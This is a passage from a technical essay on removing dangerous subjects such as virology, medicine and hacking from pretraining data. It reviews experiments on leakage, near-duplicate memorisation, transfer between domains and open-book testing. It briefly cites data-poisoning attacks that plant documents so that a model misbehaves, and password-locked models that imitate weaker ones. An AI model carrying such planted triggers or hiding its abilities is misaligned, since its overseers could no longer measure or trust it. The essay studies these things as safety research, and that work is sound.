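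These comparisons change the whole filtering method at once. To see the effect of mistakes alone, Rathi and Radford took their best token classifier and flipped some of its labels at random, in both directions, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones came out. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If the classifier's accuracy is *a* and the share of labels flipped is *r*, the new error rate is

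1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The best classifier agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time, so flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but at high error rates further errors made little difference.

This is plausible if the first medical passages a model reads teach it the common words and facts, and later ones mostly repeat them. It is bad news for anyone hoping that a good filter is good enough, since a good filter is on the steep part of the curve. The experiment also started at an 11% error rate, so it can't show how ignorant a perfectly filtered model would be. If the curve continues in the same way, the answer is considerably more ignorant than the best model they trained. (Some of that 11% may be mistakes in the reference labels.)

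Random flips leave a thin sample of everything in medicine, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of text repeatedly. It might remove nearly all of cardiology and leave most of what people write about home remedies. Two filters with the same recall could then produce models with the same average loss but very different gaps in their knowledge. On a test of home remedies, one of these models would look as if its training data had never been filtered.

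The timing of leakage also matters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when they began masking medical tokens after 40% of training instead of at the start. A team therefore can't save money by taking a partly trained ordinary model and filtering the rest of its data.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoided the labelling problem by choosing a target that is easy to recognise. They used a language model to translate a collection of very simple English children's stories into Spanish, and treated Spanish as the target domain. This gave them 466 million tokens of English and 718 million of Spanish. They could then set exactly what share of the Spanish text the hypothetical filter missed. If it missed 1%, about 7 million Spanish tokens would stay in the training data.

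A 64-million-parameter model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly as soon as the filter let through even a small share of the Spanish text. Shilov and colleagues had also corrected for words that a model has never practised producing. After training, they fitted one number for each of the 50,257 items in the vocabulary to raise or lower that item's probability everywhere. This correction reveals how common each word is in Spanish, but it gives every model the same help.

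It is hard to say how far this carries over to virology. The Spanish stories have the same plots as the English ones and use a child's vocabulary, so a model that can already generate the stories in English needs to learn only a little Spanish. Facts about particular viruses appear less often than common words, and a document that leaks one fact may not contain the others. I expect leaked virology to teach the field's vocabulary and basic ideas quickly and its specific facts much more slowly. A small leak would then have a large effect on the loss measured over whole papers and a smaller effect on scores from an exam on specific facts.

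### What counts as the same text

Deleting every copy of particular passages from the training data may not stop a model from reproducing them. Complete removal looks much easier for passages than for a whole subject, because one can search for them.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. When prompted with the first 25 tokens of each training document, the model produced exactly the next 25 for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every occurrence of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch on what was left. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

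They then tried stricter definitions of a match. Under the strictest, they deleted any 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorised sequence. The retrained model still completed about 1%, but most of these were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Deleting exact copies removed about 0.05% of the corpus, while the stricter definition, which deletes five-token matches, removed 31%. A five-token match can be just a stock phrase, so much of that 31% has no real connection with the memorised sequences. It would be hard to argue that a model trained on the remaining 69% differs from the original only in lacking those sequences.

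Near-duplicates seem to explain the 40%. Liu and colleagues picked a few of the surviving sequences at random, searched the training data for similar texts, and found near-duplicates every time. Many of the sequences are boilerplate. One website has a page for each surname that invites visitors to join its community, and the pages differ only in the name. If the filter deletes one family's page, the model can still learn the wording from thousands of others, and the prompt supplies the name.

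Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-match version with OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose training data is public. They picked 1,000 passages that the original model had memorised and trained a new version on 210 billion tokens that contained no exact copy of them. The new model still completed 74.4% of the passages. Much of what the original had memorised was software licences and other boilerplate, which probably helps to explain the high figure. To remove the exact copies, they had to replace about 1.1 billion tokens of training text, and passages that occur so often in identical form are likely to occur often in slightly different forms too.

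Both teams deliberately picked text that a model had memorised, which tends to be the most repeated text in the corpus. Most scientific findings are not repeated as often as a software licence, so the 40% and 74% figures don't estimate how much a filtered model knows about a subject. But findings can pass a filter in the same way. A paper's main result also appears in its abstract, in the press release, in later papers that cite it and perhaps in a student's lecture notes, and all of these remain after a list of known papers is removed. For a test of knowledge, a paraphrase is as good as the original, although it may not share five consecutive tokens with it.

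Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a passage from heavily damaged copies of it. They took passages too recent for several existing models to have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, different ones in each copy. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 500 million parameters could reproduce the passage word for word. No ordinary corpus contains anything like this, and they found no natural case of a model producing a deleted passage without closely related text in the data. But the experiment shows that a model can assemble a text from many partial versions, none of which a search for long matching stretches would find.

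### Whether better filters would be enough

Better engineering might solve this problem. Token filters did far better than document filters, and Rathi and Radford found that more accurate token classifiers made better filters. Lowering the threshold would also make the filter remove anything remotely suspicious. In their experiments, more aggressive filtering hurt medical ability more than other abilities, and larger models made up some of the loss in other abilities by learning more from the remaining text. That loss may be acceptable for a baseline, where ignorance matters more than usefulness.

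The most encouraging evidence is that both document and token filtering caused a bigger slowdown in Rathi and Radford's larger models.

However, this compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the unfiltered one improves with size too. Suppose that medical loss falls as A · C^(−α) in the unfiltered series and as B · C^(−β) in the filtered series, with β smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

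slowdown = (B/A)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α)

The slowdown grows with compute whenever β is smaller than α, but the filtered model's loss still falls as long as β is above zero. If β were half of α, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger, yet the larger filtered model would still be better at medicine than the smaller one. Rathi and Radford's results follow this pattern, as their filtered models improve with compute, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. The growing slowdown helps a developer who wants to keep an ability well below what it would otherwise be. However, the filtered model still improves with scale, which a zero-knowledge baseline should not do.

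Some of that improvement comes from better general English, and some may come from leaked text. The amount of leaked text grows with the training set if the filter's recall stays the same, and larger models may also learn more from each leaked document. Rathi and Radford speculate that the trend could reverse at larger scale, with very capable models learning a dangerous ability from the few samples that pass the filter. Their models were too small to test this.

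Shilov and colleagues make the related argument that larger models need more accurate filters to get the same protection. They cite work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to make a model misbehave. In that work, the number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. The analogy is only partial, because a poisoning attack usually teaches one narrow response to one trigger, using documents written to be as effective as possible. Learning virology from stray web pages is a much broader task with much worse teaching material.

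The results on memorised text are mixed. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on damaged copies, larger models were generally better at recovering the original, which supports the worry. In their pretraining experiments, though, the share of deleted sequences that models could still reproduce stayed about the same from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' models are larger still, but they are all the same size, so they can't show a trend. On present evidence, better filters would make a better baseline at any given size. It is still unknown whether a filter that works at 2 billion parameters is good enough at 200 billion.

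### Adding target text back in known amounts

Since no filter is perfect, it helps to know how much a given amount of leaked text would change a model's score. The most direct control is to train a series of models on the same filtered data, with increasing, known amounts of target text added back. Plotting the score against the amount added shows how much target text would produce a given score.

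Shilov and colleagues built such a series for their bilingual stories. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus various amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve from Spanish tokens to Spanish loss. They wanted it in order to evaluate their own alternative to filtering, which they call selective gradient masking. This method keeps the target text in the training data but lets text labelled as Spanish change only a small, reserved part of the network, and deletes that part after training. Unlabelled Spanish text can still change the rest of the network, and the question is how much of it ends up there. They define

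leakage = (Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss) / (undiscovered Spanish tokens in the training data)

In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage, the ratio of the second token count to the first, was therefore about 0.007. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, so the method seems to work better at larger sizes, at least in this very small range.

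Leakage, as the paper defines it, is the fraction of the missed text's effect that remains. A plainly filtered model always scores 1 because it is an ordinary model trained on the text the filter missed. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how good a filter is. For a filtered baseline, the useful part is the curve used to calculate the ratio.

A series built on filtered web pages starts with an unknown amount of target text, unlike one built on the English stories that Shilov and colleagues used, which they knew contained no Spanish translations. The shape of the loss curve can still give a rough idea of that amount. Suppose that loss on the target falls by a fixed step each time the amount of target text doubles. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that going from 2 billion added tokens to 4 billion lowers the loss by 0.1, and that adding the first 50 million also lowers it by 0.1. Then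 the first 50 million probably doubled the total too, which means that the filtered corpus already held the equivalent of about 50 million target tokens. If it had held only 1 million, adding 50 million would have been more than five doublings, and the loss would have fallen by over 0.5.

The 50 million is an equivalent amount, closer to an upper limit on leakage than an estimate of it, because related subjects also teach part of the target and flatten the start of the curve in the same way. The calculation also depends on the fixed-step assumption, which the experimenter should check against several points on the curve.

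The added text should resemble what the filter misses. Adding back expert-selected papers shows how leaked papers would affect the model, but the blocklist catches nearly all papers. The text that gets through is more likely to be forum posts, news stories and single paragraphs in long documents. A million tokens of these may teach much less than a million tokens of papers, or teach different things. One could add extra copies or close paraphrases of pages that the first filter missed but a second, independent filter flags. Each addition should replace the same number of ordinary tokens, so that the total amount of training stays the same.

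The main obstacle is cost, because every point on the curve requires a complete pretraining run. Bordt and Pawelczyk's approach might reduce it. They repeated the memorisation experiment as one of ten that shared a single training run and together altered only 1.8% of the data. In the same way, a team could split the target domain into subtopics and add back a different amount of each in one run to get several points. This requires that the subtopics have little to do with each other. Adding text on plant viruses, for example, would probably raise scores on animal viruses as well. Bordt and Pawelczyk suggest checking for such interference in advance by training an existing model a little further on each experiment's data separately and then on all of it together.

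## Transfer from adjacent domains

Even a perfect filter would not produce a model with zero knowledge of the subject. A model trained on data that never mentions viruses would still learn about cells, proteins and the immune system. It would also be exposed to many enzyme names that end in "-ase", and it could reject an answer that contradicts the question. All of this would help it on a virology exam.

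### How a model can learn what its data leaves out

Some of what transfers from other subjects is general skill. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. This is false, but it has the form of a definition and uses medical nouns where a medical text would. A model that can write like this will predict medical papers better than one that can't, even if it learned how definitions work from other subjects. General skill also helps on exams, where a question about a drug dose may need only multiplication.

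A model can also use facts that belong to both subjects. Viruses rely on the same genetic code as the cells they infect, in which three letters of RNA specify one amino acid. A model that learned the code from text about yeast can therefore work out how a mutation in a viral gene changes the protein. A perfect virology filter would keep that text because it isn't about viruses.

A model may also infer a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and use that fact to answer further questions, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. The researchers studied this because filtering out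 every explicit statement of a dangerous fact can leave hints to it in other documents.

Inference is the most worrying of these possibilities, but it probably contributes least to today's filtered baselines. The model in the city experiment had already learned where Paris was and only had to connect a new label to it. Its fine-tuning data consisted entirely of consistent hints, whereas hints about a virus would make up a tiny part of a web corpus. Treutlein and colleagues also found such inference unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns, and the filtered models used as baselines are small.

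### Protein models trained without viruses

The best measurements of transfer come from models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so it can be written as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters, and so picks up regularities in the chains that evolution has produced. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (October 2026) compared models trained with and without viral proteins. They were testing how well filtering protects against misuse, but their design also suits the question of transfer. Each sequence in their database is labeled with its source organism, so they could find the viral ones without a classifier that guesses from content. This makes leakage a much smaller problem than it is with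 web data.

They started from almost 50 million sequences and made four filtered versions, each of which removes everything the narrower ones do.

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close non-viral relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

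For the widest version, the team compared every viral protein with the whole database and removed any that shared at least 30% of its amino acids with a viral protein over at least 80% of the length. This removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, more than four for each viral one. These similarities exist partly because viruses pick up genes from their hosts and partly because some viruses leave copies of their genes in the host's genome. A protein labelled as bacterial may therefore have come from a virus.

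The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters, and all trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and data. At 3 billion parameters, it trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters.

Maiwald and colleagues tested the models on three tasks. One was filling in hidden amino acids, measured by cross-entropy loss in nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Another was predicting the effects of mutations. Laboratories have made large numbers of variants of certain proteins and measured how well each one works. For a mutation that replaces amino acid *a* with *b* at position *i*, the model's prediction is

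s = log p(xᵢ = b | rest of the chain) − log p(xᵢ = a | rest of the chain)

If the model assigns *b* a much lower probability than *a*, it predicts that the mutation is harmful. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and measurements, which is 1 if both put the variants in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers averaged it over 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on non-viral ones. The remaining task was to predict which amino acids at least 24 places apart in the chain lie close together when the protein folds.

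From the smallest model size to the largest, the mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the filtered model, which was trained without viruses. The filtered model therefore got 36% of the unfiltered model's gain (95% confidence interval 13 to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.232 and the filtered model's by 0.231, or 99% of the gain (interval 96 to 103%).

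This looks like transfer because the filtered models had no viral proteins to learn from. Whatever the larger one learned about viral mutations, such as which substitutions tend to stop a protein from folding, must have come from other organisms. The interval excludes zero but is wide, so the amount of transfer is uncertain.

The 36% describes how much the models gained with size, which is not the same as how much of the ability transfers. At small sizes nearly all of it does:

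| Parameters | Rise in viral loss without viruses (nats) | Change in viral mutation score without viruses | Further rise in loss without relatives (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

For the two smallest models, removing every virus from the training data made no measurable difference to the mutation score. Training on other proteins was enough to give these models whatever ability they had with viral mutations. Only the larger models had learned much that was specific to viruses. A small filtered model can therefore perform nearly as well on the target subject as the same model trained on unfiltered data, even if the filter removed all the target data.

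The 36% comes from the models that kept the close relatives, so those models may have learned from viral proteins labeled as something else. The last column of the table suggests this happened to some extent. At 3 billion parameters, removing the relatives as well added 0.086 nats to the 0.173 from removing the viruses, so the relatives account for a third of the widest filter's effect.

On 18 of the 31 viral sets, the largest model trained without viruses or their relatives still kept more than half of the unfiltered model's score (0.141 compared with about 0.257). Part of that score is a floor, since a model can score above zero just by predicting that swaps between similar amino acids are mostly harmless. The 650-million-parameter model trained without viruses or their close relatives was also still improving on viral proteins late in training. Its loss on them fell by 0.010 nats over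 the last 50,000 steps, compared with 0.037 for the unfiltered model.

### Why one virus family lost the most

Averages over all viruses hide very large differences between families. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss, and the next family accounts for under 7%. The mutation scores are similarly uneven. Only retroviruses show a clear drop, averaging 0.342 over six sets of measurements. Scores for the family that includes influenza fell by an average of 0.018 over nine sets.

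Maiwald and colleagues explain this mainly by what the unfiltered model had learned. At the largest size, its loss was 1.05 nats on retroviruses, compared with 1.64 on the next best family. Filtering can remove only what the model would otherwise have learned, which for retroviruses was a lot. Across 30 groups of viruses, the lower the unfiltered model's loss, the more the loss tended to rise after filtering (a rank correlation of about −0.5). The researchers estimated the two quantities on separate halves of the test sequences so that a chance error in one couldn't create the correlation.

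Retroviruses make up about 3% of the viral sequences that the filter removed but 18% of the viral test sequences, because the team sampled separately from groups of very different sizes. The average rise in loss after filtering therefore overstates the rise for a typical viral protein.

A small gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin is evidence of transfer only if the twin scores well above the floor. The small drop for influenza could mean that nearly everything the model knew about influenza had transferred from other proteins, or that the unfiltered model had never learned much about influenza. Maiwald and colleagues note that models of this type are relatively poor at viral proteins in general.

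### Why transfer depends on the task

Removing viruses from the training data raised the loss on hidden amino acids at every model size. It clearly reduced the precision of contact predictions only in models with at least 150 million parameters, and mutation scores only in those with at least 650 million. Within the mutation task, it worsened fitness predictions more than stability predictions. A stability experiment measures whether the protein keeps its folded shape, while a fitness experiment may measure how well a virus with the altered protein multiplies. Folding obeys the same chemistry in a virus as in yeast, so a model can learn about it from other organisms' proteins. Those proteins provide much less information about what a virus needs to enter a cell. This explanation is plausible, but only six of the viral sets measure stability, and they involve different proteins from the fitness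 sets.

Contact predictions for viral proteins depended heavily on their non-viral relatives. At 650 million parameters, precision fell by 0.41 percentage points when the filter removed only the human-infecting families, by 1.70 when it removed all viruses, and by 3.60 when it also removed the relatives. This last step accounted for more than half of the drop in precision but only about a fifth of the increase in loss on hidden amino acids (0.036 of 0.161 nats). Related proteins usually keep the same overall shape long after their sequences have diverged, so a bacterial relative is a better guide to a viral protein's contacts than to its exact amino acids.

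When the team removed only some virus families from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families. The team concluded that models rely on data from the family in question instead of readily generalising from others. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a narrow subject. However, the model could still learn about the remaining families from their own sequences, so its performance on them depended little on the removed data.

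A better comparison uses human-infecting viruses, which all four filters remove. At 650 million parameters, the model with the widest filter had a loss on these proteins 0.098 nats higher than the model that lacked only the human-infecting families. The other viruses and the non-viral relatives must therefore have taught the second model something. For scale, removing all viruses raised the loss on the same proteins by 0.361 nats. Transfer between groups was real but well short of a substitute for the missing data. (Nor was the gap hard to close, since fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for under 80 dollars' worth of computing.)

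### Biology, medicine and hacking

Subjects are harder to separate in text, and transfer is harder to distinguish from leakage. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target for removal. They labeled each article with the topic that Wikipedia's own classification service scored highest. Their narrow filter removed the biology articles, which held 3.7% of the tokens. Their wide filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained a model on each filtered dataset for as many steps as the model trained on the unfiltered data.

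The wide filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, produced a higher loss on biology than the narrow filter, so those articles had been teaching the model some biology. Some of them contain biology themselves, which the narrow filter leaves in. An article on diabetes, for example, counts as medicine but may spend several paragraphs on how cells take up glucose. Shilov and colleagues expected this and chose the extra categories because they were the most likely to contain biology. The difference between the two filters therefore combines leakage with transfer, and the experiment doesn't show how much of each there is.

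A model trained on the neighbouring subjects with selective gradient masking, the paper's own method, was better at them than the wide-filter model, but its loss on biology was higher than with either filter. A model can therefore keep some knowledge of medicine and chemistry while keeping less biology than it would under the narrow filter. This suggests that much of what the narrow filter left behind was recognisable biology, although selective gradient masking also made the model slightly worse in general.

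Removing a subject can also make a model worse at adjacent ones. The narrow filter removed no medicine, chemistry or environment articles, and the filtered model trained more on what remained. Its final loss on those subjects was still higher than the unfiltered model's, so the removed biology articles evidently help with them. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine, their largest models with token filtering did slightly worse on biology exam questions but no worse on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Either medical text helps models learn biology, or the classifier mistook some biology for medicine and removed it. If medical text does help, the remaining biology text very probably helps models learn some medicine, but Rathi and Radford did not test this by training a model without both.

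A much larger example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that, to limit misuse, the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

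The version with the cyber material improved on K3 by 57.2 points, and the released model improved by 47.7. About five-sixths of the gain therefore didn't depend on the material that Moonshot removed. General skill could explain this quite well, because to exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, run it, work out why it failed and try again, and it also practises all of these when fixing ordinary bugs.

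However, K3.1 Pro is not a filtered model in the sense used here. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that the company trained the existing model further. Leaving material out of this later training can't remove what K3 had already learned, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. K3 may also have learned a good deal about software flaws that it was not yet skilled enough to use. If so, some of the 47.7 points would come from eliciting that knowledge, with help from better general coding.

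Cyber material may also have leaked into the later training. Many ordinary coding tasks involve security, since the record of a bug fix often explains how an attacker could have used the bug. The three scores don't show how much of this material the cuts missed. To separate transfer from the rest, Moonshot would have to pretrain a model of the same size from scratch without cyber material.

### Telling transfer from leakage

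The most direct control is to exclude more text in steps and train a new model at each step. To separate transfer from leakage, the experimenter has to vary the filter's accuracy independently of the breadth of the subject it removes. If a second, more accurate pass removes more biology from the same corpus and the biology score drops, the drop was due to leakage. Once further passes no longer change the score, the experimenter can exclude chemistry too. A further drop then points to transfer, provided the chemistry texts contain no biology.

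On Wikipedia, this would mean cutting the biology passages out of the medicine articles before removing the rest of those articles. Shilov and colleagues' wide filter removed both at once. The protein experiment comes closer to the ideal because each protein has one source organism, so it can't mix domains the way an article can. Its last step is still ambiguous. If a bacterial protein is an old copy of a viral one, its effect counts as transfer when proteins are classified by organism, but looks more like leakage when they are classified by sequence. The experimenter has to define the target domain before the distinction has any meaning.

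Each step also needs a comparison model that loses the same amount of unrelated text, since a narrower corpus could lower the score by itself. If removing a subject doesn't change the score, that doesn't prove the subject contributed nothing. When chemistry and medical texts both explain how enzymes work, a model trained without one can still learn this from the other.

A check that takes less work is to see which questions the filtered model gets right. A model can't use chemistry to work out the name a laboratory gave to a virus strain, or the year someone first isolated it. If the model knows many such arbitrary facts, its training data probably contained text about the subject. If it does well only on questions it could answer by reasoning from related subjects, transfer is more likely. The questions should have no answer options, to prevent guessing. A poor result on names and dates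 wouldn't rule out leakage, though, because a model probably learns such details slowly from leaked text.

Another approach traces the model's answers back to the training data. One such method, influence functions, estimates what would happen to the loss on a test question if a particular training document had counted slightly more:

influence of z on q ≈ −∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(q) is the loss on the correct answer to question q, and ℓ(z) is the loss on document z. The gradients ∇ measure how each loss would respond to small changes in the weights, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. A strongly negative result means the document helped with the question. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

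An experimenter could estimate which training documents most helped the filtered model answer a question correctly, then read them. If the question were about a virus, a news story about that virus would be leakage, and a textbook chapter on protein folding would be transfer. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by estimated influence instead of by subject. They cite earlier work which found that influence varies widely between the words of a single document. They didn't test the idea, and it would take a lot of compute on a full corpus.

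Tracing works best when a few documents have a large influence. General skill comes from millions of documents, each with a tiny influence, so the ones ranked most influential may be there largely by chance. Inference from scattered hints is harder still to trace, because the formula treats each document separately, and a hint that is useless alone may be decisive when combined with two others. The estimates are approximate, so the experimenter should confirm them by removing the most influential documents and training again.

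### How wide the exclusion should be

Each expansion of the filter removes some transfer, but it also makes the filtered model less like the unfiltered model it is compared with. A virology filter can expand to molecular biology, then to the rest of biology, then to chemistry. By then the model knows very little about viruses, but if it does badly on a virology exam or learns slowly from virology papers, it is unclear whether it lacks virology or the background that virology students normally have. There is also no natural place to stop expanding the filter, because reading and arithmetic help with virology too.

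At first sight, the protein models largely avoid this dilemma. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and raised viral loss 1.6 times as much (0.161 nats instead of 0.102). Average loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's at every model size, so widening the filter appears to have barely affected performance on other proteins.

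But the average could barely change even if the model got worse on the proteins that the widest filter removed. These close relatives make up about 4% of the non-viral database, so a random sample of 3,000 non-viral test proteins should contain about 120 of them. If the loss on those had risen by 0.1 nats, the average would have risen by only 0.004. Scoring the relatives separately would show whether this happened. The Wikipedia experiment did score the neighbouring subjects separately, and the wide filter clearly made the model worse on them, as expected when a filter removes those subjects altogether.

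How much training data to filter out depends on what the baseline is for. Someone who wants to know what virology papers teach a model should remove only virology. The filtered and unfiltered models then both benefit from chemistry, and comparing them cancels out most of that benefit. Someone who needs a model that can't do the task at all has to remove adjacent subjects too, which makes the two models less closely matched. It would help to train both baselines and report how much the answer changes between them.

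### Whether transferred ability counts as knowledge

A person who speaks Spanish can read a fair amount of an Italian newspaper. This person doesn't quite know Italian but isn't a beginner either, since a month of lessons will take them much further than it takes someone who speaks only Korean. A filtered model is in a similar position with a subject if it was trained on related subjects.

Under the definition Greenblatt and colleagues use, a model has a capability if a reasonable prompt can bring it out, regardless of where the ability came from. A model that can work out from general biochemistry what a viral enzyme does has that capability in virology, even if it was never trained on virology. This definition seems right for judging danger, because someone who wants to misuse the model won't care which documents the ability came from.

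Most transferred ability lies between stored knowledge and reasoning on the spot, so it is hard to classify even if "knowledge" means only what a model has stored. The distinction is clear when a model recalls a strain's name or multiplies two numbers in a dosage question. The protein models, however, don't reason in words, and they predict viral mutations better because they apply general regularities they have stored to new proteins. Whether to call this knowledge of viruses is partly a matter of taste.

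A model's ability to recognise medical words doesn't settle how much medicine it knows either. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models' internal activity distinguished medical from non-medical words almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, and that the difference shrank as the models got larger. But the filtered models did poorly at telling words from neurology papers apart from words from infectious disease papers. Rathi and Radford suspect that in the first task the models were mostly separating words they had been trained on from words they had not, which requires no medical knowledge.

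Fine-tuning can elicit an answer from a model that never saw the subject, if the model can already derive that answer from related subjects. A few examples may be enough to show it what kind of answer is wanted. But if the answer depends on an arbitrary fact, the fine-tuning data has to teach it. The same filtered model can therefore need teaching on one question and only elicitation on the next, so an experimenter should sort the questions by whether related subjects could supply the answer before using the model as the reference for "never learned".

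## Removed material supplied in the prompt

A model that learned nothing about a subject in pretraining can still answer questions on it if the prompt contains the answers. The test can then supply the material the filter removed, and improving the filter will not prevent this.

### How a prompt can teach

In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt to do something it couldn't do otherwise. Suppose a prompt explains that a "brillet" is a small bridge for frogs and then asks whether a brillet could hold a car. A reasonably good model will answer no, although the word appeared in none of its training documents. Fine-tuning would have changed the model's weights, θ. The prompt leaves them alone and changes only what the model has in front of it:

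p(answer | question; θ) becomes p(answer | passage, question; θ)

Without the passage, the model is as ignorant as before.

Models learn to use information in the prompt because doing so helps them predict almost any text. A character's name at the start of a story tends to come back later, and a paper's abstract previews much of its content. The network's attention layers, which let it draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one, learn to find and reuse such information. Text on every subject provides this practice, so nearly all of the practice remains when virology is removed from the training data. A filtered model should therefore be able to read about viruses fairly well, as long as it can handle the vocabulary.

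An elicitation test that puts subject matter in the prompt also teaches the model about the subject. If a model's score rises when the experimenter adds a passage, the passage may have helped the model use something it already knew, or it may have contained the answer.

### The open-book experiment

O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to test their models' ability to use supplied material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions from 1,000 abstracts of the expert-selected biology papers. Each question had to have a single right answer that experts would know without the abstract. It also had to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial for them with it. The models answered the questions closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

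The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book version but much better on the open-book version, where it was only slightly behind the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book version to a search tool that always finds the right page and never returns anything misleading.

The filtered models score about 9 points above chance on the WMDP-Bio questions that remain after the guessable ones are removed, but their closed-book score on the new questions is near chance. This suggests that the new questions' answer options contain fewer clues, so most of the open-book gain must come from the abstracts.

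Even if both models read equally well, the unfiltered model could score slightly higher because it can combine the passage with knowledge in its weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both find the answer in the abstract 85% of the time, and that the unfiltered model already knows the answer to 30% of the questions it misreads. Ignoring lucky guesses, it would score 89.5% and the filtered model 85%. The filtered model may also misunderstand technical terms it has rarely seen.

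The experiment tests reading more than reasoning. When the abstract makes a question trivial, a model can often answer it by finding the option whose wording matches the text. It would be harder to predict the result of applying a laboratory method described in the abstract to a different virus. A filtered model might do much worse than its unfiltered counterpart on such questions, because the abstract leaves out background that virologists take for granted.

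### Models that fail with the answer in view

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, the method behind their suppressed model, to the filtered models. The resulting models did badly even when the abstract contained the answer. They had the same pretraining as the filtered models that did well, so a lack of stored facts can't explain the failure. Circuit breaking evidently disrupts a model's ability to read biothreat text as well as to recall it.

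The answer options are also text in the prompt, and circuit breaking seems to interfere with the models' use of them too. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the public page for the unfiltered model, lists closed-book scores for most of the suite. Some of the models combine circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which trains a model against deliberate disturbances of its internal activity.

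| Model | Remaining multiple-choice questions | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Strict filter, circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% |
| Strict filter, circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| Mixed filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Mixed filter, circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% |
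| Mixed filter, circuit breaking with adversarial training | 30.0% | 23.9% |

Circuit breaking lowered the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by 4 to 10 points but barely changed their cloze scores, which were already near chance. This is probably because the filtered models had been picking up cues from the answer options and circuit breaking stopped them. It may also have destroyed fragments of knowledge too weak to show up on cloze.

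General damage probably isn't the main cause. Plain circuit breaking did lower the strictly filtered model's scores on two general benchmarks by several points. But the version with adversarial training lost only about 1 point on one of them and nothing on the other, and its multiple-choice score on biology still fell by almost 8 points.

The circuit-broken models in O'Brien and colleagues' open-book comparison had been filtered first, but a suppressed model made from the unfiltered one would probably fail the test in the same way. Other kinds of suppression may have different effects. A password-locked model learns to imitate a weaker model, so it might be able to answer from a passage if the weaker model could. Failing the test is therefore evidence of one kind of suppression, but a model that passes may still have been suppressed in another way. The failure is also easy to undo. When O'Brien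 and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the biology papers and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences held.

### Stored facts and the ability to use them

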